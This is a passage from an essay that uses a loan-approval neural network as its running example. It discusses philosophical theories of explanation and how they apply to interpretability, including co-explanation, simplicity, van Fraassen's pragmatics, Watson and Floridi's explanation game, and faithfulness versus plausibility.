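An exact law such as the loan formula has zero co-explanation because, given the applicants' figures, it assigns a probability of 1 to each actual decision and to any combination of them. Kitcher would still call the formula highly unifying because it covers 4,221 decisions with one pattern. A complete list of the decisions also scores zero. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge in a footnote that co-explanation requires data that can vary.

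An explanation can lose co-explanation even as its overall fit improves. Suppose we know the loan formula except for the penalty, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3 points per missed payment. One applicant earns 40,000 and has missed two payments, and another earns 50,000 and has missed three. If the penalty is 1, they score 6 and 7, and the network approves both. If it is 3, they score 2 and 1, and the network refuses both. Until we learn the penalty, these applicants are like the matching coins, and the explanation of their refusals has 1 bit of co-explanation. Once we know the penalty is 3, the explanation has none. Its overall fit has improved from −1 bit to 0, because descriptiveness rose by 2 bits while co-explanation fell by 1.

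Co-explanation thus measures how much the observations reveal about one another while something remains unknown. This is useful during an investigation, but people usually mean something else when they praise a law for unifying the facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification as the co-explanation we should expect if the explanation is true, so their measure has the same limit. They count appeals to general laws as a separate virtue, but they define this one in words, without a formula.

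### Whether the formula captures Deutsch's idea

Deutsch would probably not accept that the formula captures what he means by "hard to vary". If every bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability, hv(E) is the right-hand side of Bayes' rule without the normalising constant, so the formula amounts to Bayesian reasoning with a preference for simplicity. Elton reports that Deutsch calls Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations, a "misconception". Deutsch's *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015) also presents a scientific method that does not use probabilities or degrees of belief.

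We can test whether the formula gives the right verdict on the myth. Replacing Demeter with another goddess whose name is equally long changes neither the accuracy nor the length, so the score stays the same. If a local maximum allows ties, this substitution doesn't count against the myth. If it doesn't allow ties, the loan formula fails too, because changing "2 × income" to "income × 2" is also a small edit that leaves the score unchanged. To distinguish the two cases, we have to know that replacing the goddess changes what the explanation claims about the world, while reordering the multiplication does not. The formula doesn't represent this difference, which is central to Deutsch's objection.

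Elton's suggestion for internal variability comes closer, which is to measure how many different models of a given kind predict equally well. Many equally good variants would count against an explanation. Elton knows of no easy way to calculate this for a neural network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a measure of how ad hoc an addition to an explanation is, based on a test by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. If someone adds a hypothesis H to an explanation E to deal with an awkward fact, and B is our background knowledge, the measure is

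P(H) − P(H | E, B)

This measure is positive if E and B make H less likely. But many ad hoc additions are irrelevant to what we already believe, rather than in conflict with it. If someone explains an unexpected approval by saying that the network favours people born on a Tuesday, and nothing we know bears on this, the two probabilities are equal and the addition scores zero. The measure also can't exceed P(H), so an addition with a prior probability of one in a thousand can score at most 0.001. More far-fetched additions therefore have lower maximum scores, which seems backwards.

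### Ratings of four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess how far four methods from mechanistic interpretability take into account each virtue on their list. They don't judge whether any particular explanation is good.

| Method | What researchers do | Credited with | Criticised for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Sort inputs or internal activity into groups and use one typical member to represent each | Falsifiability; a level of detail that researchers can adjust | Low accuracy on complex models; no causal steps |
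| Sparse autoencoders | Train a second network to rewrite internal activity as a mix of a few features from a large dictionary | Accuracy; falsifiability; tests on new data | Features that may be easy to vary; no general laws |
| Circuits | Find the connected parts that produce one behaviour | Causal steps; accuracy; falsifiability | Little unification; no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Turn an existing explanation into a proof about the network's performance | Accuracy; simplicity; precision; causal steps | No known way to get useful results for much larger models |

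Their criticism of sparse autoencoders applies Deutsch's idea. Some features the method finds have almost no effect on what the network does, so researchers could change them freely. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, much as astronomers could add circles to Ptolemy's system.

Compact proofs do best by this standard. The aim is to prove, with as little computation as possible, that a network performs at least to a certain level. A good explanation should make the proof shorter or the guarantee stronger. Suppose the bank wants to prove that its network always agrees with the loan formula. It could run the network on all 4,221 possible applicants, at 2,650 multiplications each, for a total of 11,185,650.

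Suppose someone can prove from the weights that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. For each number of missed payments up to twelve, the bank then needs to test only the incomes just below and just at the pass mark. With thirteen or more, the formula refuses even someone who earns 200,000, so one test for each number is enough. That makes 34 runs and 90,100 multiplications, plus the work of proving the claim about income. The shortcut works only if that claim is true, because nobody could prove a false one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Gross and colleagues, who found that faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees.

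The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgement. They publish a rubric with three levels for most virtues, so other people could repeat the ratings, but phrases such as "makes limited effort" leave plenty of room for disagreement. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs, and Ayonrinde on a version of sparse autoencoders that the two recommend. The comparison is uneven too, because compact proofs only evaluate existing explanations, while the other methods also produce them. The ratings are more useful for identifying neglected virtues than for ranking the methods.

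### Simplicity and the choice of language

Many of these comparisons depend on simplicity, and different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is the length of its description, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity with 4 features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 3 features from a dictionary of 1,000,000. The second description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features, but the first is more concise. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and picking one out of 1,000,000 takes about 20, so the first description needs about 40 bits and the second about 60 (ignoring the strength of each feature and the dictionaries themselves). Ayonrinde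 reports that switching from parsimony to conciseness solved several problems with sparse autoencoders, including a tendency to split one feature into many.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so choosing conciseness as the virtue does not by itself determine which explanation is better. The lookup table takes 56 bits in the auditor's language. In a language with a 3-bit word for that exact list, its score would be −3, and it would easily outscore the rule. Elton similarly notes that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine. Peter Lipton mentions the more general suspicion that simplicity is an artefact of how people happen to formulate a hypothesis.

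Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program, so the length of a theory's shortest description differs between two such languages by at most the size of the translator. That difference hardly matters for a theory that covers millions of observations, but it could easily determine whether a 20-bit rule about eight decisions counts as simpler than its rivals.

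Co-explanation also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the data. We could record how the first of the matching coins landed and whether the two matched, instead of how each one landed. The first coin's result has a probability of 1/2 and the match has a probability of 1, so their product is 1/2, the same as the joint probability. Co-explanation therefore drops from 1 bit to 0, and descriptiveness rises by 1 bit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe the same effect with a patient's temperature and blood oxygen, and they treat the choice of variables as part of a shared background that usually stays fixed.

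Tests on new observations are less vulnerable to the choice of wording than measures of simplicity are. Giving the lookup table a short name shortens it, but the auditor still has to guess the next four decisions, so the table's fruitfulness is 0.0625 in any language. Someone who suspects that an explanation is simple only because of its wording can therefore wait and test it on cases it was not made to fit.

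### Whether virtues indicate truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that, other things being equal, an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. They cite Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) for a detailed defense of the link between many of the virtues and truth. *Against Inference to the Best Explanation* describes this as the central dispute about that kind of inference, since opponents deny that a theory's explanatory success is a reason to think it more probable.

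The claim is more plausible for some virtues than for others. Accuracy raises an explanation's probability by Bayes' rule, provided that its rivals fit the data less well. Precision, however, makes an explanation riskier at first, and raises its probability only after its risky predictions succeed. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own examples compares the statement that dropped objects fall with the statement that they fall at 9.8 metres per second squared. The second is more precise, but it can't be more likely to be true, because whenever it is true, the first is too. General relativity became more probable in 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight and the result matched the theory's earlier prediction.

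An explanation can also have too much of some virtues. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, conspiracy theories often account for odd facts that the official story leaves unexplained, and connect many events through a few hidden plotters. But these theories tend not to be simple, because each piece of contrary evidence requires another cover-up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, so a poor balance of virtues does not prove an explanation false.

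Simplicity is the hardest virtue to justify, because it enters the calculation before any data do. Peter Lipton asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He thinks this worry may be overdone, because David Hume's argument that past experience cannot prove a method will be reliable in future applies to every way of reasoning beyond the evidence. One popular defence, which Lipton attributes to Hilary Putnam, is that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not true. But this defence infers truth from explanatory success, which is the kind of inference in dispute.

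Bas van Fraassen's 1989 objection would apply even if the virtues were excellent guides. Ranking explanations identifies the best of those we have thought of, but they may all be false, in which case we have chosen the best of "a bad lot". Suppose one candidate has a 0.9 probability of being true if the truth is among the candidates, but the probability that the truth is among them is only 0.2. The candidate's overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

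The auditor is in this position. The rule about missed payments is better than the lookup table by nearly every measure, but it is false, because the network also uses income and would refuse someone with no missed payments who earns 10,000. The auditor's candidates did not include the loan formula, and comparing the rule with the table could not have revealed that it was missing.

Peter Lipton partly anticipates the problem by saying that people should accept the best available explanation only if it is also "sufficiently good". Judging this requires a standard that does not depend on which rivals are available. Researchers who study neural networks sometimes have such a standard, because they can intervene on the network and check the result. If they swap the penalty between every pair of applicants in the loan network, a false hypothesis about it will fail at least one test, even if nobody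 has thought of a better one. In a large model, they can test only a sample, so a false hypothesis may still pass.

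## Good explanations as answers to someone's question

According to pragmatic theories of explanation, an explanation is good for a particular person, who has a particular question and usually a reason for asking it. Suppose an applicant and a loan officer both ask why the bank refused the applicant a loan. The applicant knows their own income and payment record but has never seen the formula, while the officer knows the formula by heart but has not opened the file. "Each missed payment lowers the score by 3 points" is correct and simple, but it helps only the applicant, because the officer already knows it.

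### The parts of a why-question

The best-known theory of this kind is that of van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, who later made the objection about the best of a bad lot. He argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. To call a man a son is to relate him to a parent, and to call a statement an explanation is likewise to relate it to a question. A theory of explanation therefore has to begin with why-questions, which he analyses as

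Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact someone asks about. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". For it to be correct, the topic and A must be true, the alternatives must be false, and A must stand in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives.

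For the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments, the topic is the refusal. If R covers whatever in an application makes a difference to the decision, the answer still varies with the contrast:

| Why did the network refuse the applicant... | Answer |
|---|---|
| rather than approve them? | They missed two payments and not one (which would give a score of 5), or they earn 40,000 and not 50,000 (a score of 4) |
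| but approve a neighbour who earns 40,000 and missed one payment? | The second missed payment; their incomes are the same |
| but approve a colleague who earns 60,000 and missed two payments? | The difference in income; their payment records are the same |
| this year but approve them last year, when they earned 40,000 and had missed one payment? | The payment they have missed since |

Some questions have no answer because they assume something false. If the network refused both the applicant and the neighbour, nobody can explain why it refused only the applicant, and the bank should point out the mistake. Van Fraassen's theory separates questions we should reject from questions we can't answer yet, which he counts as a merit.

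The relevance relation can change while the topic and contrast stay the same. Miller reports an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asks why planets are spherical and why ball bearings are spherical. We explain the shape of planets with physics, since they are not round for any purpose, but we explain the shape of ball bearings with the designer's reason for making them round. Similarly, "Because the bank loses money when borrowers default" is a good answer for someone who wants to know the purpose of the refusal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which figure in the application to dispute.

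Van Fraassen also compares correct answers. A better answer is more probable given what we know, favours the topic more strongly over its alternatives, and does not become irrelevant once we know another answer. Suppose people south of the river miss more payments on average. Learning that the applicant lives there makes the refusal less surprising, but the address becomes irrelevant once we know about the two missed payments.

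This analysis offers a way to deal with the flagpole, whose shadow does not seem to explain its height. Van Fraassen tells a story about a man who built a tower just high enough that at every sunset its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen suggests that in this context the length of the shadow does explain the height of the tower. A defender of causal accounts can easily reply that the man's wish for such a shadow explains the height, and that he had this wish before he built the tower.

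Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) treats explaining as an act, like promising or warning. Someone explains a matter when they say something with the intention of making it understandable, by getting the listener to know that what they say is a correct answer. Whether the explanation is good depends on what kind of answer the listener needs. The bank's formula might suit a regulator but not an applicant who only wants to know whether to apply again next year.

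### Whether anything can explain anything

The relevance relation is the weak point of van Fraassen's theory, because he places almost no restrictions on it. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, show that any true statement can therefore be a correct answer to a why-question. For example, if R is defined as a relation that only "Paris is in France" bears to the refusal and its contrast, then "The network refused the applicant because Paris is in France" is a correct answer. They also describe a less artificial case, in which someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth would then explain the date of his death.

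Van Fraassen could exclude such relations by requiring R to be a real connection, such as a causal one. But then he would need a theory of which connections are real, and he would again face the old problems about laws, causes and irrelevant facts. Salmon and Kitcher conclude that pragmatics alone cannot solve these problems.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that Salmon and Kitcher misunderstand the role of context. A person who asks a question can't make up a relevance relation, because the context supplies it, including the scientific theories that the people involved accept. This excludes the stars from a conversation between physicists, but not from one between astrologers unless we add that the astrologers are wrong about what depends on what, which is what Salmon and Kitcher were asking for.

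We lose little by accepting the restriction for a neural network. On Woodward's account, a fact about the application is relevant if changing it would have changed the decision to the one the person had in mind, so the relevance relation doesn't have to come from context. The applicant's question then sets the contrast, and experiments on the network establish which answers are correct. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the stronger idea that context decides whether an explanation is true, though it calls the idea enticing and attributes parts of it to van Fraassen and to Woodward himself. If the paper is right, an applicant who asks about the neighbour and is told about their own income has heard a true statement about the cause of the refusal, but one that doesn't answer their question.

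According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that contrastive questions require a new theory of explanation, and thinks traditional theories can handle them even if every causal explanation is contrastive. The loan example supports this to some extent, because anyone with the formula can answer all four questions in the table. But they would need to know which question the applicant had asked to choose the right answer.

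### How people explain things to one another

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain events in everyday life. The survey's main findings are that explanations are contrastive, that people select a few causes from many, that causes matter more to them than probabilities, and that explaining is a social activity.

People often leave the contrast unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it shut, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since she would have had the same reason to do that. Peter Lipton proposed that to explain why one thing happened and not another, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. This makes the explainer's task easier. Miller imagines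 a program that classifies small animals by their legs, eyes and wings. To explain why it called one animal a fly and not a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has five eyes where a beetle has two. Its six legs are irrelevant because beetles have six as well. The difficulty is to find out which contrast the person has in mind, and Miller suggests assuming, when there is no other clue, that they are comparing the event with the normal case. (Some philosophers, including Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, deny that every why-question has a hidden contrast. Someone may just be curious how a fact came about.)

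Even a simple event has more causes than anyone would list. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a short story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Denis Hilton later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the story. When Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, most people changed the route. When he had taken his usual route but left work early, they more often changed the time. People who imagined being relatives of the truck's driver tended to change something the driver had done. Other studies found that people prefer to cite deliberate actions. Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued that people look for abnormal conditions. This would explain why "faulty seals" seems a better explanation of the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* than "oxygen in the atmosphere", which was also present at every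 successful launch.

If most of the bank's applicants earn about 40,000 and few have missed a payment, these findings suggest that the applicant will expect to hear about the missed payments. Either a higher income or one fewer missed payment would have reversed the decision, so the formula alone is no basis for citing the missed payments rather than the income.

Miller's example about probabilities is a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam. Telling them that most students got about 50% will not satisfy them. Explaining why most students got that mark would be better, and explaining why this student did would be better still. The example relies on the reader's intuition, but it seems right, and it also applies to the bank. Someone told that "the network refuses most people with your record" could still ask why.

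The social side of explanation has more direct experimental support. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a report on the character of George, a student charged with assault after a fight at school, and on the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to someone they believed already knew about his character, the circumstances, or neither. Participants tended to choose causes that the listener was unlikely to know. In Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal version of this idea, an explanation rules out some of the possibilities that the listener had left open. An applicant who knows the formula but not what is in the file needs to be told about the two missed payments, while an officer who has read the file but does not know the formula needs to be told about the 3-point penalty.

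True but irrelevant information can mislead people. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told some people that a student called David studied for 3 hours a week and others that he studied for 31, and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant details about David made both groups' predictions less extreme. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when people learned that the details had been chosen at random, which suggests that it arose because people assumed they would be told only what mattered. If the bank's letter lists the applicant's age and postcode beside the missed payments, the applicant may conclude that the missed payments counted for less than they did.

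Nearly all of these experiments are about human actions and accidents, so applying their results to neural networks assumes that people want the same things from an explanation of a machine. Miller cites an argument that they will, because people attribute human traits to artificial agents. That seems more likely for a chatbot than for a formula that scores loans.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies three of the properties to systems that make plans, such as robots. Its method, called model reconciliation, compares the robot's model of the task with what the person believes that model to be. An explanation corrects the person's beliefs just enough for the robot's plan to make sense. It is social because it depends on what this person believes, selective because it leaves out everything else, and contrastive because it implicitly compares the robot's plan with any plan the person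 might have expected. Suppose the applicant expected an approval because they believed that a missed payment subtracts 1 point. Correcting that number to 3 is enough to explain the decision, so the bank doesn't need to mention the weight on income, which the applicant already knew.

### What the listener has to grasp

A letter can answer the right question without helping the applicant understand. Several philosophers have therefore asked what it takes to understand an explanation, a question Hempel thought belonged to psychology.

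Henk de Regt calls a scientific theory intelligible to scientists who can anticipate its consequences without calculating, a test he developed with Dennis Dieks. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them and fits the evidence. Intelligibility depends on their skills as well as on the theory, so a theory can be intelligible to one generation of physicists and not to another.

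Michael Strevens stays closer to the older view. He holds that to understand why something happened is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He contrasts this with understanding *with* a theory, which is the ability to use the theory to predict or explain things. Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* illustrates the difference with a physicist who uses Newton's mechanics to explain how billiard balls move. Newton's theory is strictly false, so on this view she does not fully understand why the balls move as they do, but she clearly understands the theory. Similarly, if the bank retrains its network and an officer keeps using the old formula, the officer still understands *with* the formula but no longer understands why the network refuses people.

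Kareem Khalifa goes further than Strevens and argues that a theory of how we know explanations can capture everything philosophically interesting about understanding. If so, "grasping" is just a kind of knowledge. De Regt would object that someone can know an explanation because an expert told them, yet be unable to use it.

Erasmus and colleagues separate having an explanation from understanding it, so they would object to making the listener's understanding part of what an explanation is. Ordinary speech supports them, since a teacher can say "I explained it twice and they still didn't understand". The objection is strongest against Räz, who requires explanations to be understandable. It has less force against Achinstein, who requires only that the speaker intend to make something understandable and so would agree that the teacher explained it. It also has less force against van Fraassen,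 who requires an answer to the question but doesn't require the listener to understand it. Even if the objection is right, the listener's abilities clearly matter when the teacher chooses which explanation to try next.

### Different people, different explanations

Páez proposes aiming directly at understanding neural networks instead of looking for explanations in the traditional sense. One reason is that philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque model, because its predictions do not trace back to particular causal paths inside it. But a model can provide understanding without being entirely true. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels to make the system easy to follow, but it has to show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. Páez borrows the phrase "true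 enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for models of this kind, and wants simplified models of neural networks to be as faithful as possible, with their limits stated openly.

Páez also argues that explanations have to suit their audience. A science student can hope to become an expert and master the best explanations in the field, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a model is not expected to become a computer scientist. Trust depends on the audience too, because two people with the same explanation may reasonably differ about whether to rely on a model if one of them has more to lose.

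The argument about audiences is stronger than the argument about truth. Páez says that deep networks involve randomness, but this mostly affects their training. Watson and Floridi point out that a trained model usually gives the same output for the same input, and that anyone with access can query it easily. Researchers can also intervene on its internal parts. True causal explanations of a large network may be hard to find, but that doesn't make them impossible. Páez is not a relativist, though, and complains that the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein lack "any sort of objectivity".

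In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Carlos Zednik holds that a system is opaque to a particular person when that person lacks the knowledge their role requires. The people who operate the bank's network need to know what it does, meaning which inputs lead to which decisions. The applicant needs to know why it does this, in terms of what the inputs represent in the world. The engineers who built the network may also need to know how it arrives at a decision and where in the network a particular step happens. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt reports a broader list from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, which includes explanations of who is responsible for a system, what data it used, and what steps its owners took to make it fair and safe. These explanations don't describe how the network works, but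 an applicant who wants to appeal may first need to know who is responsible.

In *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022), which is about medical AI, Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson hold that something is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information from which they can draw the inferences they need for the purposes of the conversation. The network may be explainable to an officer who has to predict its decisions but not to an engineer who has to repair it. The definition also makes explainability depend on the explainer, so the bank's network could become explainable because the bank hired someone who is good at explaining. This is sensible if the applicant cares whether anyone at the bank can help them, though it sounds odd as a claim about the network.

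### The explanation game

Watson and Floridi turn the pragmatic view into a procedure with scores. Their game has two idealised players, Alice, who wants an explanation of one output, and Bob, who helps her and can query the model as often as he likes. If Alice is the refused applicant, she begins by stating the decision she wants explained and the one she expected or hoped for. She also chooses a level of abstraction (she would rather hear about income than about weights), and lists the actions open to her, her hypotheses about the cause, how probable she thinks each is, and how much each outcome would be worth to her. The game then runs as follows:

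1. Bob translates the network's inputs and outputs into terms that suit Alice, such as "two or more missed payments".
2. If Alice asks about something that the network does not take as an input, such as ethnicity, Bob trains an extra model to estimate it from the inputs, such as a postcode.
3. Bob runs the network on many invented applicants and records the decisions in the translated terms.
4. He fits a simple model to these records, for example a short list of rules.
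5. Alice asks what would happen if things were different. Bob answers from his simple model and tells her how often it is wrong.
6. After many such questions, Alice has her own mental model of Bob's model.
7. She revises the probabilities of her hypotheses.
8. She works out which action is now best for her.

Bob can then try other models or other translations. Each explanation gets scores for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy depends on how often Bob's model disagrees with the network, and simplicity depends on how often Alice is wrong about Bob's model. An explanation is therefore simple if Alice can predict what follows from it, so Watson and Floridi avoid the problem of measuring simplicity by the length of a description. Relevance is the value that Alice expects from her best action after hearing the explanation.

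Suppose Bob tests two explanations on twelve applicants, who earn 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 and have missed between zero and three payments. The first is that the network refuses anyone who has missed two or more. This is wrong about the applicant who earns 30,000 and missed one payment (a score of 3) and about the one who earns 50,000 and missed two (a score of 4). The second is the complete formula, which is never wrong, but suppose that Alice makes mistakes when she works it out in her head:

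| Bob's explanation | Bob's model disagrees with the network | Alice is wrong about Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The complete formula | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

If the two explanations are equally relevant, neither is better in every respect. An explanation is on what economists call the Pareto frontier if improving it on one score would make it worse on another. Watson and Floridi prove that the game almost surely reaches this frontier if the players' models are not too flexible, the data determine the answers to Alice's questions, and Alice is rational. Every explanation on the frontier may still be too inaccurate or too complicated for her, in which case she has to lower her standards or start again with different inputs.

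The relevance score is the most original part of the game. Watson and Floridi introduce it with a bank that approves anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law protects race but not wealth. It refuses Alice, who is black and poor, and tells her that the reason was her finances. Of the four combinations of race and wealth, the rule "approve the wealthy" is wrong only about poor white applicants, and the rule "approve white people" is wrong only about rich black ones. Both have an error of 0.25, and both are easy to follow. But Alice can sue only over race. Watson and Floridi suppose that suing is worth 5 to her if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was, that not suing is worth 0, and that hearing either explanation makes her 90% sure of it. The expected value of suing is then

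after "wealth": 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
after "race": 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

Her best action is worth 0 in the first case (she does not sue) and 4.4 in the second, so the explanation by race is better. They say no existing method takes the user's interests into account in this way. LIME does not even let the user choose a contrast, and in effect compares each output with the average one.

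The example is a good argument for relevance, but the score does not quite measure it. Before Alice hears anything, she thinks race and wealth are equally likely, so suing has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2 and she would sue. Only the explanation by wealth changes this decision. The score measures how good Alice's prospects look to her after the explanation, so a warning that saved her from a hopeless lawsuit would score badly. The bank's answer is bad because it leads her to drop a case she could win, and she cannot tell this from her own beliefs. Bob could do better than either explanation by telling her that the bank refuses people who are neither white nor wealthy, which is correct in all four cases and almost as simple.

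Watson and Floridi argue that the game does not make explanation a matter of taste. Once Alice has stated her question, beliefs and interests, the scores are objective, and one explanation can be plainly better than another. This is a fair reply, because a price also depends on the choice of currency without being a matter of taste. They admit that few people could supply all the inputs, and suggest that teams of people and software could play the parts of Alice and Bob. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, adds that the game does not require an endless series of explanations of explanations, because each game stops when it has served its own Alice, and anyone with a further question starts a new one.

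### Whether "understanding" brings the circle back

Many of these authors rely on the word "understanding", which also made interpretability hard to define. Beisbart and Räz recommend explicating both interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding, but warn that this achieves little unless it is clear what understanding is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) lists developing a useful account of understanding among the field's open problems, and notes that understanding a single prediction may differ in kind from understanding a whole model.

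It is circular to define an explanation as whatever produces understanding and then define understanding as having an explanation. Strevens avoids this by defining explanation independently, in terms of the causes that make a difference, and using that to define understanding. But his definition of understanding contains "grasp", so nobody can apply it to a loan officer without a way to tell whether the officer has grasped something. Van Fraassen's definition doesn't use "understand" or any related word, but it is incomplete because it doesn't restrict the relevance relation.

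De Regt's account and Nyrup and Robinson's account pass the substitution test more easily, because they replace understanding with abilities. "The officer understands the formula" becomes "the officer can tell, without calculating, that a higher income never lowers the score", or "the officer can draw the inferences that the job requires". An examiner can check either ability. Watson and Floridi's simplicity score passes for the same reason, though Alice could do well on it by memorising Bob's answers. Miller reports a remedy from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who argued that a test of understanding should include new questions as well as recall. Douglas Walton built such a test into a formal model of explanatory dialogue, in which the explainer examines the listener before the conversation ends.

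The examiner has to ask about the network's decisions rather than about the bank's letter. Suppose the letter wrongly states that a missed payment loses an applicant 1 point. An applicant who has read it carefully can still answer any question about the letter correctly, including questions about incomes and payment records that it never mentions. They will fail only if the examiner compares their answers with the network's decisions.

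## Whether a satisfying explanation is a good one

Suppose the bank's letter to the refused applicant gives the penalty for a missed payment as 5 points, when it is 3. The stated penalty still leads to a refusal, since 8 − 10 = −2, and the applicant may be satisfied. But the letter will mislead them if one of the missed payments later drops off their record. They will expect a score of 8 − 5 = 3 and another refusal, but the network would give them 5 and approve the loan.

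If good explanations are correct accounts of laws and causes, the applicant's satisfaction doesn't affect whether the letter is good. Pragmatic theories make the quality of an explanation depend on the listener, so they seem to give the listener's opinion more weight. How much weight it deserves depends partly on how often explanations satisfy people without being correct, which experiments can help measure.

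### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The 5-point letter is plausible but unfaithful. Their own example is a model with an extra component that learns to write justifications from ones people wrote. This training makes the text sound like a person's reasons, but doesn't ensure that it describes what the model did. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

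They conclude that researchers should not use people's opinions of an explanation to measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model. The advice is sound, but the reason is slightly overstated. A loan officer can discover that the 5-point letter is wrong by running the network on an applicant with one missed payment, without understanding any of its weights. This doesn't undermine the advice, because the officer would be testing the network rather than giving an opinion of the letter.

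*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of the person explaining, not a property of the explanation. People explain things to persuade, but also to teach, to check their own understanding or to assign blame. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in explanations of AI is an ethical issue.

Faithfulness is harder to measure, since nobody can look up how a network reached its decision. Researchers can compare an explanation's intermediate values with the network's, but only if the explanation has any. A common alternative is erasure, in which they remove the inputs listed as important in an explanation and check whether the output changes. Setting the refused applicant's missed payments to zero raises the score from 2 to 8 and gets the loan approved, so the missed payments mattered. But the loan is still refused if their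 income is set to zero, or replaced with the average income, if that is also 40,000. By this test, income did not matter, although an income of 50,000 would have reversed the decision.

Other tests depend on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without defending it, and the loan formula and the loan network are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so they want researchers to measure how faithful each method is for particular tasks and inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks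 and models.

More plausible explanations may nevertheless tend to be more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated explanations written by language models on six aspects, such as clarity. Its ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness based on interventions inside the models, on both datasets examined. The paper urges caution because the sample was small, and the judge was a language model instead of a person. The correlation may also arise because more capable models write explanations that are better in every respect, in which case it wouldn't help anyone choose between two explanations of the same answer.

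### The sense of understanding

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Ptolemy was confident that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and Galen no doubt felt that he understood melancholy when he attributed it to black bile. Trout traces the feeling partly to two well-documented biases.

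One of these is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they thought had occurred, and lower ones to the rest. After three to six months, 84% showed this bias. Trout points out that anyone who explains an event is in the same position, because they already know how it turned out.

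The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which causes of death were more frequent and what odds they would give that their answers were correct. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1, only 85–90% were right. Experts show the same bias in their own subjects. Trout worries most that people who have the feeling stop looking for a better explanation.

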